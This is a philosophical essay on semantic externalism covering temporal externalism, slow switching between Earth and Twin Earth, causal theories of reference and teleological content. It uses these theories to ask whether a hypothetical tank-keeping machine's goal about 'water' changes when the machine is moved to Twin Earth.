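The word's extension is settled at a given moment if it is the same in every possible course of history that passes through that moment. If the future was open, then the extension of "ave" was unsettled before the planes came. A word's meaning can depend on later events without backward causation. A claim made in 1995 that Bill Clinton would win re-election was true because of what happened in 1996, and nobody thinks the election caused anything in 1995. Jackman accepts that "ave" would never have had a determinate meaning if the islanders had died out before seeing a plane, or had split into two groups that resolved the question differently.

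Wilson suggested a less surprising account, based on the philosopher Hartry Field's idea of partial reference. Before the planes came, "ave" partly referred to birds and partly to flying things. "Some aves are tasty" was true because it is true on either reading. "All aves lay eggs" was neither true nor false, because aeroplanes do not lay eggs. When Edwin encountered the planes, the word came to refer fully to one or the other. Jackman admits that there may be no conclusive argument against this account, but thinks that anyone who already lets a community's past and present usage fix content has little reason to prefer it. He underrates its appeal, because it explains why Edwin's word seemed indefinite at the time, and its only drawback is that it makes Edwin slightly wrong about his own past.

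### Would anyone defer to the future?

Brown (2000) objected that temporal externalism does not fit the way people treat language. We defer to our contemporaries, but we don't regard future usage as relevant to whether what we say now is true. Suppose linguists in 1820 had a well-supported theory of how words change, and it wrongly predicted that people would come to apply "Grant's zebra" to several different-looking kinds of zebra. If temporal externalism were true, the prediction would have been strong evidence that not all Grant's zebras have striped feet. Brown thinks naturalists at the time would instead have taken it as a sign that the word's meaning was going to change.

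Jackman agrees that they would, but replies that such a linguistic theory predicts pragmatic changes, while temporal externalism concerns only epistemic ones. If he learned that scientists three years from now will no longer class a certain substance as a protein, he would probably conclude that it isn't one. He also distinguishes people's opinions about meaning from how they interpret one another. Many people would deny that the future affects what they mean, but externalists keep Burge's argument even though many would also deny that their neighbours affect what they mean.

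The reply answers only the part of the objection about the linguists. Someone who learns that scientists will stop classifying a substance as a protein has a reason to change their mind now, because those future scientists presumably know something that today's do not. If Edwin could see both of his possible futures, however, he would find that people in each had good reasons for what they said, and he would have no reason to defer to one group over the other. Jackman argues that people who end up in one future are still entitled to the improvement they have made, even if another was possible. He claims only that people would defer to later usage in such cases, and leaves open whether they ought to.

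A few other philosophers have defended temporal externalism. Stoneham's *Temporal Externalism* (2003) rejects another of Brown's objections, that the view has implausible consequences for what biologists can know. Ball's *Definition and Dispute* (2024) extends the view to arguments over definitions, which he thinks help determine what the disputed words meant all along. Haukioja's *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) makes the more modest claim that the view can be true of some natural kind terms and some proper names.

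### If the builders' descendants redefine "water"

Suppose that a century after the tank-keeper's journey, its builders' descendants on Earth decide that "water" covers XYZ as well as H2O. The machine is still filling its tank on Twin Earth, and nobody tells it about the decision.

On the private-concept view, the decision makes no difference. The machine does not tell the two liquids apart, so its concept, if it has one, already covered both on Earth.

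Followers of Burge have to decide whether the tank-keeper defers to anyone. Bert gives up his belief when the doctor corrects him, but the machine cannot take in a correction. Any deference must therefore come from the engineers who gave it the goal and who used "water" as other English speakers of their day did. (A language model may differ, since it learned its words from human writing.) If the engineers' usage fixes the goal, the goal is like the jailer's promise. It still concerns water in the engineers' sense, and the tank of XYZ is still a failure. If the goal instead depended on current usage on Earth, the machine would acquire a new goal on the day of the decision, while on a distant planet and out of contact with its makers. The hermit's case counts against that.

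For a temporal externalist, it matters why the descendants changed the word. If they were trading with Twin Earth and found it convenient to use one name for both liquids, the word's meaning has changed and the old goal is unaffected. But suppose they discovered that H2O and XYZ share a property that the builders would have recognised as what makes a liquid water. If the builders' usage had not ruled this out, their word covered XYZ all along. In that case the tank was full of water on the machine's first night on Twin Earth, although nobody could have known it for another hundred years.

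Builders who knew their chemistry had probably left no room for later usage to settle what their word meant. Jackman suggests that the meaning of "gold" may have been settled as early as 1750, and once a meaning is settled, later usage cannot alter what people meant before. If the meaning of the builders' word was unsettled and their descendants died out before considering XYZ, there would never be a fact about whether a tank of XYZ fulfilled the goal, although a tank of H2O would fulfil it and an empty tank would not.

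## Slow switching: four accounts of what happens to a moved thinker

When the builders' descendants redefined "water", the language changed and the machine stayed where it was. In a slow switch, the thinker moves, while each planet keeps its liquid and its way of talking. Burge described such a case in 1988 to ask whether people can know their own thoughts if externalism is true, and most of the debate since then has been about that question. But everyone in the debate has to make some assumption about how the move affects the traveller's thoughts, and these assumptions differ.

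### The first hour, the first weeks and the years after

Kraay (2002), in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, quotes Burge's description of a person who unknowingly moves back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth several times, staying long enough each time to pick up the local concepts. After decades, someone tells the traveller about the moves and asks when they happened. The traveller can't say, because comparing the thoughts doesn't show which belong to which planet.

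In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Boghossian imagines someone asking the traveller, shortly after Earth's concept of arthritis has displaced Twin Earth's, whether they have recently had thoughts involving a similar but distinct concept. The traveller would presumably say no, but externalists think the correct answer is yes.

A single move is enough to raise the question about goals. In the first hour after waking on Twin Earth, Oscar points to a glass of XYZ and says "That's water." Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, holds that a traveller who says this is wrong, because his thoughts are still about H2O. During the first weeks Oscar drinks and washes in XYZ, and talks about it with people who have never called anything else "water". No particular day stands out as the one on which his word changed meaning. After several years, which is the most exact figure anyone gives,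 he points to another glass and says the same thing, and now he is right.

Externalists expect Oscar's thoughts to keep their old content at first because his past still ties his word "water" to H2O. He learned the word on Earth, from people who used it for H2O, and every sample he had encountered was H2O. If content changed as soon as his surroundings did, "water" would work like "here", and Burge had already argued that it does not. Boghossian concludes that a thought's content can't depend simply on where the thinker is when the thought occurs.

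They expect a new content later because of his long contact with XYZ and its users. An extreme case makes this easier to accept. If Oscar had moved at five and lived to ninety, it would be odd to say that he was wrong about every glass of "water" for eighty-five years, while his neighbours were right when they said the same thing about the same glasses.

Now give Oscar a goal. On Earth he decided that he would one day have a garden pond full of water. Twenty years after the move he digs the pond on Twin Earth and fills it with XYZ. Whether he has what he wanted depends on what has happened to his concept of water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on a classification by the philosopher Sven Bernecker, describes several possibilities, of which four matter most here:

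- Replacement: a concept of XYZ has taken the place of his concept of water. The pond fulfils the goal he has now, but this is not the goal he had on Earth.
- Addition: he has gained a concept of XYZ and kept his concept of water. Whether the pond fulfils his goal depends on which concept the goal involves.
- One concept for both liquids: his word now expresses a concept that is true of H2O and XYZ alike. The pond fulfils his goal, and a pond of H2O would have done so too.
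- Indeterminacy: nothing settles which concept his word expresses, so nothing settles whether the pond fulfils his goal.

### Does the old concept go?

For a long time, philosophers usually described slow switching as replacement. Boghossian did so for simplicity, though he found the version with two concepts coherent and "a lot more interesting". Peter Ludlow and Anthony Brueckner have been the main defenders of replacement, and Bernecker also defended it in the 1990s.

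Ludlow reasoned that if a thinker's current surroundings fix the content of thoughts, they must also fix the content of memories, since memories have content too. Kraay quotes him as saying that Oscar's old contents "must surely fade out of the picture", because Oscar now has new causal and social relations. Some of Oscar's true memories therefore become false. When he recalls that he found water delicious as a child, he attributes to his younger self a thought about a liquid the child had never tasted.

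Ludlow's premise also makes it hard to see why the switch should be slow. If only current surroundings mattered, Oscar's concept would change on arrival. Something from his past must delay the change, and whatever preserves the old content for a few weeks might preserve some of it permanently.

Burge wrote in 1998 that he had never had replacement in mind: "Cohabitation was always the assumed case." Gibbons defends the same view, arguing that it is easy to see how contact with a new substance could give someone a new concept, but not how it could take an old one away. If Oscar remembers his first swim in the ocean and says that the water was very salty, he seems to be talking about the liquid he swam in.

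Defenders of this account have to answer a question that Boghossian raised in a note. If Oscar has both concepts, what makes a particular thought involve one rather than the other? He expresses both with the same word, they feel the same to him, and they play the same part in his reasoning.

Gibbons answers with an example about two cousins, both called Vinnie, who look alike and come from different sides of your family. You have met each separately and believe they are one person. When your mother's relatives discuss a wedding over dinner, you remember seeing Vinnie dance there and say, "Vinnie sure can dance." Later, when your father's relatives discuss a party, you remember the other Vinnie dancing at it and say the same words. Gibbons thinks you clearly referred to a different man each time because the remarks came from different sources, even though you think of "Vinnie" in the same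 way both times.

Similarly, Oscar's thought is about H2O if it comes from a memory stored on Earth, and about XYZ if it comes from what he has seen on Twin Earth. If he draws a conclusion from both, both contribute to its content. Because he doesn't know that there are two liquids, he treats what he learns about one as evidence about the other. If he sees XYZ with a purplish glint, he may conclude that he was wrong to think, back on Earth, that water never has one.

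Ludlow objected that the addition account turns good reasoning into bad. Suppose Oscar falls into some XYZ and thinks "water is wet". He remembers having the same thought on Earth, and concludes that he has thought that water is wet at least twice. If the new thought is about XYZ and the remembered one is about H2O, his conclusion doesn't follow. Kraay accepts this and compares Oscar to someone who sees Phosphorus in the morning and Hesperus in the evening and concludes that they have seen two stars, when both names belong to Venus. This reply is fair, because we should expect someone whose liquids have been secretly swapped to make this kind of mistake, and should be more suspicious of an account on which he made none.

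Kraay also points out that neither side offers scientific evidence about what memory retains. Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, makes a similar complaint about the wider debate on slow switching and self-knowledge. Addition is the better account on the philosophical arguments alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea that the content of memories changes with the thinker's surroundings has lost support, and both Bernecker and Ludlow have moved away from it.

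If addition is right, what Oscar's goal is about depends on where it came from. If he has carried it unchanged since his years on Earth, it is about H2O, and the pond does not achieve it. If he forgot the plan and formed a new one after admiring a neighbour's pond, it is about XYZ. Many long-held plans fit neither description, because people keep revising them in response to what they see around them.

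### Both liquids, or neither in particular

Bernecker suggested in 1998 that for a while just after a switch, the traveller may have a concept that refers to both liquids. Kraay calls this relatively uncontroversial, but it conflicts with Gibbons's account of the first hour. If Oscar's concept already covered XYZ when he pointed to his first glass, "That's water" was true. The suggestion fits better a few weeks later, when Oscar has interacted with both liquids. His word might then resemble "jade", which is true of two minerals.

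Crane and Segal also held that one concept covers both liquids, but they thought Oscar and his twin had it all along. If they are right, the move does not change Oscar's goal. If the move creates the wider concept, his goal does change, because XYZ can now fulfill it and could not before.

Indeterminacy is easiest to see with the cousins. Suppose you believe that Vinnie is a lawyer, partly because of something one cousin said and partly because you saw the other leave an office. Gibbons accepts that many such thoughts are not determinately about either man, and suggests treating them with Field's idea of partial reference, which Wilson applied to the islanders' word "ave". Oscar's goal for his pond could be indeterminate in the same way after twenty years of revision. A dry pond would still fail to meet it, since it contains neither liquid, but there would be no fact about whether a pond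 of XYZ met it.

What the thinker cares about may determine whether a mixed history produces a wide concept or an indeterminate one. If Oscar wants only something clear and wet for his fish, both liquids meet his standard. If he intends "water" to apply to whatever has the same hidden structure as his samples, but his samples have two structures, his intention doesn't pick out either liquid.

### Water with gin

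Jane Heal tested these accounts in 1998 on a single sentence. Years after the move, Oscar remarks that water is now the only thing he drinks, but that long ago he drank water with gin in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two arguments about what he means. The first begins with the present:

1. Oscar's first use of "water" is about XYZ, because it helps to express a thought about the liquid in front of him.
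2. His second use has the same content as his first.
3. So his second use is about XYZ too.

The other begins with the past:

1. Oscar's second use of "water" is about H2O, because it helps to express a memory of the liquid on Earth.
2. His first use has the same content as his second.
3. So his first use is about H2O too.

Michael Tye used the first line of thought to support the view that memories shift. Heal replied that the second is just as natural and may give the better reading for some purposes. Both lines of thought rely on the idea that Oscar is comparing his past and present dealings with one liquid, so his word must have the same content throughout.

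Each way of reading the remark has different results for whether it is true:

| How to read "water" | Water is all he drinks now | Long ago he drank water with gin |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ both times | True | False |
| H2O both times | False | True |
| XYZ the first time, H2O the second | True | True |
| Either liquid, both times | True | True |

The third reading suits the addition account. It makes everything Oscar says true, but he is wrong to think he is comparing his past and present use of a single liquid. A concept that covers both liquids preserves the comparison and makes the remark true, which is a point in its favour. On the indeterminacy account, "water" could be about H2O or XYZ, but must be about the same one throughout. Oddly, neither half of the remark is then definitely false, but the whole is false whichever liquid "water" is about.

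### When is a switch complete?

Heal noted that in the first few days, Oscar would cite samples from both planets to explain what he means by "water." She therefore asked under what conditions a switch is complete.

She answers that new remembered samples take over as the standards for "water". Her reason is that people can use such words only because they remember particular specimens and can usually recognise them again. The new standards must therefore be specimens that the traveller can both remember and identify.

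On Heal's account, the old specimens stop being standards even though Oscar still remembers them, because he must also be able to find them again. If you asked him to show you the lake where he skated as a boy, he would remember a lake of H2O but take you to its double on Twin Earth, which is full of XYZ.

Heal's answer doesn't give a date for the change, and probably no answer could, since Oscar collects new specimens one at a time. Different accounts could therefore be true at different stages. Oscar's concept could be indeterminate, or cover both liquids, while his specimens are mixed, and a new concept could later replace the old one or exist alongside it.

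Sanford Goldberg proposed a more practical rule in 2005. By default, we should interpret Oscar's words and beliefs by his current surroundings. He named three circumstances that may override the default:

- Oscar has only just arrived.
- His reasons for a belief make sense only if the belief is about his earlier surroundings.
- He means to report a particular event from memory, and the event took place on Earth.

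Goldberg was less sure that the second or third is enough on its own. He suggested that either is enough if Oscar, on hearing about the switch, would also reject the Twin Earth reading of what he had said.

The rule gives the remark about gin the third reading in the table. Oscar's present drinking falls under the default. When he speaks of the past, he means the stuff he once mixed with gin, and if he learned about the switch, he would surely say that it was the liquid on Earth.

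Goldberg wrote about assertions and beliefs, but the last test also suits goals. Oscar might be dismayed to hear that his pond contains XYZ, or he might shrug and say it looks lovely. His reaction is some evidence of what he wanted. However, Gibbons argues that telling someone about a switch changes their concepts. Once Oscar knows there are two liquids, he stops using facts about one as evidence about the other, and he needs two new concepts to keep them apart. By the time he reacts, then, Oscar no longer has quite the concepts he had when he dug the pond, and he may be making up his mind about a distinction he had never drawn.

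### Are switches common?

Ludlow argued that people can be switched without leaving Earth. The American who takes her word "chicory" to England could be an example, since the British call that plant "endive" and use "chicory" for the plant Americans call "endive", and most people can't tell the two apart. "Pragmatism" names different but similar doctrines in different philosophical circles, so a philosopher who moves between circles could be switched in the same way. Ludlow thought that such switches might be as common as words with several meanings. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* argues that if concepts often switched, people would have to take the possibility seriously even for concepts that had never switched.

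The usual reply is that these cases are too brief to count as slow switches. A philosopher who spends an afternoon at a conference of rival pragmatists has not stayed long enough to acquire their concept, just as Oscar has not acquired a concept of XYZ in his first hour on Twin Earth. This reply works for visits but not for emigration, because an emigrant who has bought, cooked and discussed "endive" in London for twenty years has had as much opportunity to acquire the local concept as Oscar had on Twin Earth. Slow switches therefore probably happen in real life, though less often than Ludlow supposed.

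### What changes inside the traveller

These accounts explain the shift in content mostly by what the traveller picks up: habits, conversations, memories of specimens and the ability to recognise them. Oscar's brain has changed by the time his concept has, so the slow switch is not an example of a goal changing while everything inside the thinker stays the same.

Suppose that on the night of the move Oscar also lost the ability to form lasting memories. Every morning he remembers Earth and nothing since. After ten years on Twin Earth, he would still explain "water" by citing a bath he had in his last week on Earth and the lake he skated on the winter before. He could add the glass in front of him, but he would forget it by the next day. On Heal's account, his switch would never get past its first day. In *Remembering Memory*, Bernecker (2025) describes his view that memory requires at least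 a minimal trace of the past. If so, ten years that leave no trace in Oscar cannot give him new standards.

The strictly fixed tank-keeper has no memories of Earth either, and it never had specimens of its own to serve as standards. If its goal was ever about water, something else made it so, such as its builders' intentions. Because it stores nothing, its tenth year on Twin Earth is like a traveller's first hour there, when externalists would expect the traveller's thoughts to keep their old content.

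A tank-keeper that logs its readings is a little more like Oscar, because its time on Twin Earth leaves a record. But a list of float levels doesn't enable the machine to recognise anything, and it has no effect on whether the valve opens. Adding memory does not make a system a slow-switched thinker unless the system uses what it stores in something like the way Oscar does.

Someone who thinks that the fixed machine does come to want XYZ can reply that its history has changed even though its circuits haven't. It has controlled a tank of XYZ for ten years, whether or not it has any record of them, and externalists already accept that a thinker's past can help to fix content. But the reply also assumes that contact can give a state new content even when it leaves no trace in the thinker. Oscar's case can't be used to test that assumption, because his contact with XYZ and his memories of it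 build up together.

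## How a word or thought acquires a new referent

Whether ten years beside a tank of XYZ can give a machine a new goal depends on what kind of contact with a thing makes a word or thought refer to it. Philosophers of language have studied this mainly through proper names, because it is easier to tell when a name has acquired a new referent. Several of them have extended their answers to words like "gold" and "water".

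### Kripke's chain

Speakers can use a name to refer to someone even if they know little about that person or have false beliefs about them. Kripke made this point against the once common view that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. *Reference* (Devitt 1998) gives the example of Peano. Almost everyone who has heard of Peano thinks he discovered Peano's axioms, but Dedekind did. People who make this mistake are still talking about Peano.

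In Kripke's alternative, someone first names a thing, usually in its presence. Other people learn the name, intending to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from, and pass it on in the same way. A speaker today refers to the thing originally named, whatever the speaker believes about it. Kripke and Putnam gave much the same account of words for kinds of stuff, except that the word is first applied to samples of the stuff.

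The tank-keeper's chain would run from early samples of water, through generations of English speakers and then its builders, to a state in its memory. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) likewise starts from the idea that an imagined credit-scoring program's outputs are about credit risk because of the program's causal history.

A speaker can deliberately give an existing name a new referent, as when Kripke imagined hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to a pet aardvark. Without such a decision, a pure chain theory predicts that a name keeps its referent forever, because nobody can change who named what in the past. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) describes a dog called Randy who becomes famous as "Candy" because of a typing error. On this theory, "Candy" still refers to Randy. The theory likewise implies that the tank-keeper's goal would still be about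 water after a million years on Twin Earth, but it also implies that a traveller who moved there at five and stayed until ninety would still use the word "water" to refer to water.

### "Madagascar"

In 1973 the philosopher Gareth Evans argued that names sometimes change their referents by accident. "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and wrote about it as an island. In Michaelson's slightly simplified account of what followed, European map-makers drew a large island off Africa's east coast and labelled it with Polo's name. In about 1500 a storm blew the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias off course to a large island, which he took for the one on the map. *Madagascar revisited* (Burgess 2014) dates the decisive change of reference to the 16th century.

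Everyone in this chain meant to use the name as earlier speakers had, yet "Madagascar" now refers to the island. An unbroken chain of speakers with this intention is therefore not enough to preserve a name's reference.

Kripke's defenders could require that each speaker's intention to keep a name's referent succeed. Michael Dummett objected that this makes the theory trivial, because it then amounts to the claim that a name keeps its referent when everyone succeeds in keeping it. Kripke replied in 1974 that a speaker can have two intentions at once. Suppose you see a man raking leaves and say "Smith is raking leaves", but the man is Jones. You intend to use "Smith" for Smith and also to talk about the man in front of you. If a whole community made the same mistake every day, the intention to talk about the man in front of them could become habitual and override the older one. Noonan notes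 in *The Problem of Reference Change* that Kripke called this explanation vague and tentative.

### The dominant source

Evans proposed a different account. He compared the information that speakers associate with a name to a dossier, and held that the name refers to the dominant causal source of that information. He thought this was so even if something else fits the information better, just as you see the object that causes your visual impression even if another object would match the impression better.

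A dossier can have more than one source. When you mistake Jones for Smith, Jones becomes the source of one item in your dossier on Smith, but Smith remains the source of nearly everything else. If such mistakes continue long enough, the dominant source can change. In Evans's example, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there as a hermit, and some older villagers mistake him for Turnip. The younger villagers learn the name from them. Once the older villagers have died, everyone uses "Turnip" for the hermit, and most of what they associate with the name comes from him.

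Even then, the name may still refer to the young fortune-seeker. The stories about him might matter so much to the villagers that, if they learned the truth, they would say the hermit isn't Turnip after all. In that case Evans counted the fortune-seeker as the dominant source. Dominance therefore depends on how the people who use the name would react to the facts, not on which source supplied more items of information.

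Noonan argues that this makes the theory hard to distinguish from a refined version of the old one, on which a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions that matter most to its users. The same reactions would settle which descriptions matter most, so the two theories could never assign a name different referents. The objection is a good one, and it also exposes a difficulty in applying Evans's account to simple machines, because a float gauge and a valve can't learn the truth and react to it.

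### Many ties instead of one

Devitt keeps Kripke's causal chains but connects them to a name's bearer at many points. *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names* (Devitt 2025) defines a grounding as the causal link between a speaker and an object that is, or was, the focus of the speaker's perception. The first naming is one grounding, and speakers add another each time they use the name because they are looking at its bearer.

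Reference changes when the pattern of groundings changes. Sailors and settlers used "Madagascar" thousands of times while looking at the island, and eventually few people used it while looking at the mainland. Evans also imagined two babies being accidentally switched soon after their mothers named them. The man everyone calls Jack got his name because a woman gave it to the other baby, but it now refers to him because people have used it in a lifetime of encounters with him.

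Devitt separates what a speaker refers to on one occasion from what the speaker's word refers to. During the Vietnam War, a cynical journalist watches General Westmoreland at his desk and remarks that Napoleon is inventing his body count. The journalist is talking about Westmoreland, but the name "Napoleon" still refers to Napoleon. What a speaker's name refers to depends on the speaker's lasting disposition to use it for thoughts about a certain object, which Devitt describes as an entry in the speaker's "mental lexicon".

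Devitt acknowledges a weakness in groundings called the qua-problem (from the Latin for "as"). People ground the word "horse" in a few horses, but those animals are also mammals, and some are pets or investments. The causal link to the animals is the same under each description, so something else has to explain why the word applies to all horses and not to all mammals. Similarly, the tank-keeper's contact with water was also contact with a clear liquid and with a coolant. If its state was tied to the samples as clear liquid, the state already applied to XYZ before the move, so the move did not change what it referred to.

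### When would the tie move?

Suppose the state was tied to water as H2O, and that new ties to XYZ can outweigh the old ones. How many new ties would that require? To illustrate with invented figures, consider a version of the tank-keeper that stores its readings and uses them to adjust its valve. It encounters water on Earth 500 times a day for 20 days, or 10,000 times in total, and then encounters XYZ 500 times a day.

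If every encounter counts equally and the majority determines the referent, 500 encounters a day with XYZ match the earlier 10,000 on day 20 and outnumber them on day 21. One reason to give recent encounters more weight is that a word with centuries of use could otherwise hardly ever change its referent. But there are many ways to weight them, and a cautious theorist might require more than a bare majority.

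| Rule | Calculation | Day |
|---|---|---|
| All encounters count equally; XYZ draws level | 500*d* = 10,000 | 20 |
| Only the latest 10,000 encounters count; XYZ draws level | 500*d* = 10,000 − 500*d* | 10 |
| An encounter's weight halves every ten days; XYZ takes the lead | 3,465 for XYZ against 3,001 for water | 9 |
| XYZ must supply two-thirds of all encounters | 500*d* = 2 × 10,000 | 40 |
| XYZ must supply nine-tenths of all encounters | 500*d* = 9 × 10,000 | 180 |

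Even the number of encounters depends on what we count as one. We get five hundred a day by counting each reading, about one every three minutes. If we count an unbroken period of contact as one encounter, the machine has had one with each liquid, so the two liquids are tied on the first night.

Michaelson objects that Devitt and Evans both need a way to weigh different uses of a name against each other, and that neither supplies the details. Giving recent uses a lot of weight lets names change referent too easily, but giving them little weight implies that Dias and his crew spent months on the island saying false things about the African mainland.

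These rules give dates from day 9 to day 180, and nothing in the idea of a grounding favours one of them. A blurred boundary alone would not be a fault, since nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult. Any exact date also has an odd consequence for goals. Under the majority rule, a tank filled with XYZ on day 20 and left alone would change from a failure to a success overnight, although the liquid had not changed and the machine had only taken a few hundred more readings.

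Michaelson tries to avoid counting with a view close to temporal externalism. When Dias called the island "Madagascar", he began a new practice because other people went on using the name for it. He was also still taking part in the old practice, so there may be no simple answer to what he was referring to. This view fits the first weeks after a switch well, but Michaelson doesn't claim to know when the old practice ends.

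### Newton's "mass"

Field's idea of partial reference describes such an in-between period more exactly. He introduced it in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) to deal with scientific words whose users had failed to draw a distinction. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his example of "mass" as Newton's followers used it. Relativity theory distinguishes a body's proper mass, which is the same at any speed, from its relativistic mass, which increases with speed. Even at the Earth's orbital speed, the two differ by only about five parts in a billion, so Newtonians had no reason to separate them.

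Newtonian physicists held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, and that its mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true only of proper mass. Field concluded that there is no fact about which of the two quantities their word "mass" referred to, and that it partially referred to both.

As with the islanders' "ave", some statements containing the word are still true. An assignment of a referent is admissible if nothing about the word's use rules it out. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible assignment, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "Bodies have mass" is therefore true, while each of the two Newtonian claims is neither true nor false. Someone who asserts both together says something false, because no single quantity makes both true.

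The same rule applies to goals, with fulfilment in place of truth. Suppose that after some weeks on Twin Earth, "water" in the tank-keeper's goal could be assigned either H2O or XYZ as its referent. A tank full of XYZ fulfils the goal if the referent is XYZ but not if it is H2O, so the goal is neither determinately fulfilled nor determinately frustrated.

Suppose it is indeterminate whether the machine's word "water" refers to H2O or XYZ, and its tank holds half of each. The goal of having a tank full of water then fails on both assignments, because the tank is full of neither liquid. If the machine instead had a single concept covering both liquids, the same tank would fulfil the goal. An owner could guard against the indeterminacy by installing two tanks and filling one with each liquid. The goal of having at least one tank full of water would then be determinately fulfilled, although there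 would be no fact about which tank fulfilled it.

Partial reference removes the sudden change on day 20, but something must still determine the thresholds at which XYZ becomes an admissible assignment and H2O stops being one.

### Encounters that leave no trace

If only encounters that leave a trace count, then the strictly fixed tank-keeper has had no encounters that count with either water or its replacement, and it never will, so any tie between its goal and water must have come from its builders.

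Evans's account requires a source that supplies information to a dossier. The fixed machine's settings, such as the density for which its builders calibrated the float, are a dossier of a sort. The builders worked out these settings using water, and XYZ adds nothing to them. Each new reading carries information about XYZ, but the machine has only one reading at a time, in its tenth year as on its first night. If one reading could outweigh the settings, the goal would have changed at once, and externalists deny that such an immediate change happens in Oscar's case. If one reading can't outweigh the settings on the first night, it can't later either.

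Evans thought that speakers can lose a referent. Someone overhears a conversation in a pub about Louis XIII and joins in, referring to the king. Years later they have forgotten the conversation and connect the name "Louis" with a basketball player. Evans denied that they are still speaking of the king, and he mocked the idea that the power to refer is a "magic trick" that nobody can lose. But this loss depends on forgetting, so the example doesn't apply to the fixed machine, which keeps everything its builders gave it. The machine's inability to react to the facts doesn't matter here either, because water is the only candidate for the source of its settings.

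Devitt's definition of a grounding doesn't include a lasting trace, so if a gauge can perceive at all, each movement of the float causally links it to XYZ. But what a word refers to depends on the speaker's standing disposition, and the machine's disposition has the same causes after ten years as it had on the first night, all of them on Earth. XYZ can determine at most what the machine is responding to at the moment, as Westmoreland did for the journalist. People on Twin Earth who read the machine's reports may use "water" for XYZ, but their usage cannot affect its state unless someone alters the machine.

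In a causal theory of reference, a past event matters because the present use of a word descends from it. The fixed machine's encounters with XYZ over the ten years are effects of its goal, not causes of it, so they don't count simply because they happened. They would need to count for some other reason, for example that people on Twin Earth have kept the machine in service because it fills their tank with XYZ.

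## Content fixed by selection, learning or later correction

People can keep a machine running because it is useful to them without changing anything inside it. If their reasons help determine what its states are about, even a system whose internals never change could acquire a new goal. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a vending machine that seems to undergo a similar change.

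### A coin detector in Panama

The machine contains a device that tells US quarters from other objects. When a quarter drops in, the device goes into a physical state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Q means, roughly, "this is a US quarter". The device is fallible, because certain worthless metal discs also put it into Q. These cases would not count as mistakes if Q meant "quarter or disc of that kind". In Dennett's view, the device is a quarter detector only because the people who design, build, own and use it intend it to detect quarters.

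Now someone installs the device in a drinks machine in Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 carry a different design, but they match US quarters in weight, thickness, diameter and metal, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The device therefore accepts them too. If its job is now to detect quarter-balboas, a US quarter counts as a fake in Panama, just as a quarter-balboa did in the United States.

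After ten years of quarters, the first quarter-balboa drops in. What the device's state means at that moment depends, for Dennett, on how the device came to be there:

- If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, that is now its job, and its first acceptance correctly identifies a quarter-balboa.
- If it arrived by mistake or coincidence, its first acceptance means nothing. Once the people in charge notice that it is useful and put it to work, which may happen almost at once, its later acceptances mean "this is a quarter-balboa".

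He also allows for a brief period of confusion, in which there may be no fact about which job the device has.

Suppose the device has a counter, which stands at 1,435,792 when the device leaves the United States, and nobody resets it. The first coin in Panama adds one to the old total. Dennett thinks this simple memory does not tie the device to its old job if the franchise holder chose the device for the new one. That seems right, because the total has no effect on which coins the device accepts or on what anyone uses it for.

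If a company on Twin Earth bought the tank-keeper to keep a tank full of XYZ, then by the same reasoning the machine has a new goal on its first night. If the shippers sent it to the wrong planet, what it does that night serves no goal, and it acquires one when the locals start to rely on it. In both cases, the number of readings it has taken doesn't affect its goal.

The verdict on accidental arrivals is hard to accept. An umbrella left on a train is still for keeping off the rain, even before anyone claims it. Likewise, it seems more natural to say that the stray device is still a quarter detector and that its first acceptance of a coin in Panama is a mistake.

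### Proper functions

Dennett's notion of what a thing is for comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who set out a theory of "proper functions" in 1984. A thing's proper function is, roughly, what earlier things of its kind did that explains why such things still exist. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals with hearts survived because of the pumping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of such theories usually take a thing's function to be the effects that led natural selection, or some similar process, to favour it. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is why doctors can call it defective. In the same way, a mental state can have a content that doesn't match the facts.

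In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan applies the theory to frogs, which flick their tongues at flies but will also swallow lead pellets. She argues that the signal from the frog's eye isn't about small dark specks, because specks as such did nothing to produce the next generation of frogs. It is vague whether the signal is about flies, nutrition or certain proteins, but she thinks this vagueness is confined to the particular case.

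Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, discusses certain marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward, so the bacteria swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. If someone moved them to the southern hemisphere, the same magnets would lead them up to the surface, where they would die.

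The philosopher Fred Dretske, who used this example in 1986, took the magnets' state to be about magnetic north, which would make it accurate in both hemispheres. Millikan's reasoning about frogs suggests that the state is about oxygen-free water, because the magnets helped earlier bacteria by leading them to it. On this reading, a transplanted bacterium is unchanged inside and is still, in effect, aiming for oxygen-free water, but it is going the wrong way.

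A tank-keeper shipped to the wrong place would be in the same position, because people built such machines to keep tanks full of water, and a shipping error doesn't change that history.

But the tank-keeper is a harder case than the bacteria, because water with oxygen and water without it affect a bacterium differently, whereas XYZ would have done everything that H2O did. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a milder form of this problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates with rabbits. In the example, certain neurons make rabbits freeze when a dog is near, and rabbits with these neurons survive more often. The neurons also fire at things that merely look like dogs, so we need to explain why they are about dogs in particular. One answer is that only real dogs eat rabbits. No similar answer works for XYZ, because it would have quenched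 thirst and lifted floats just as water did.

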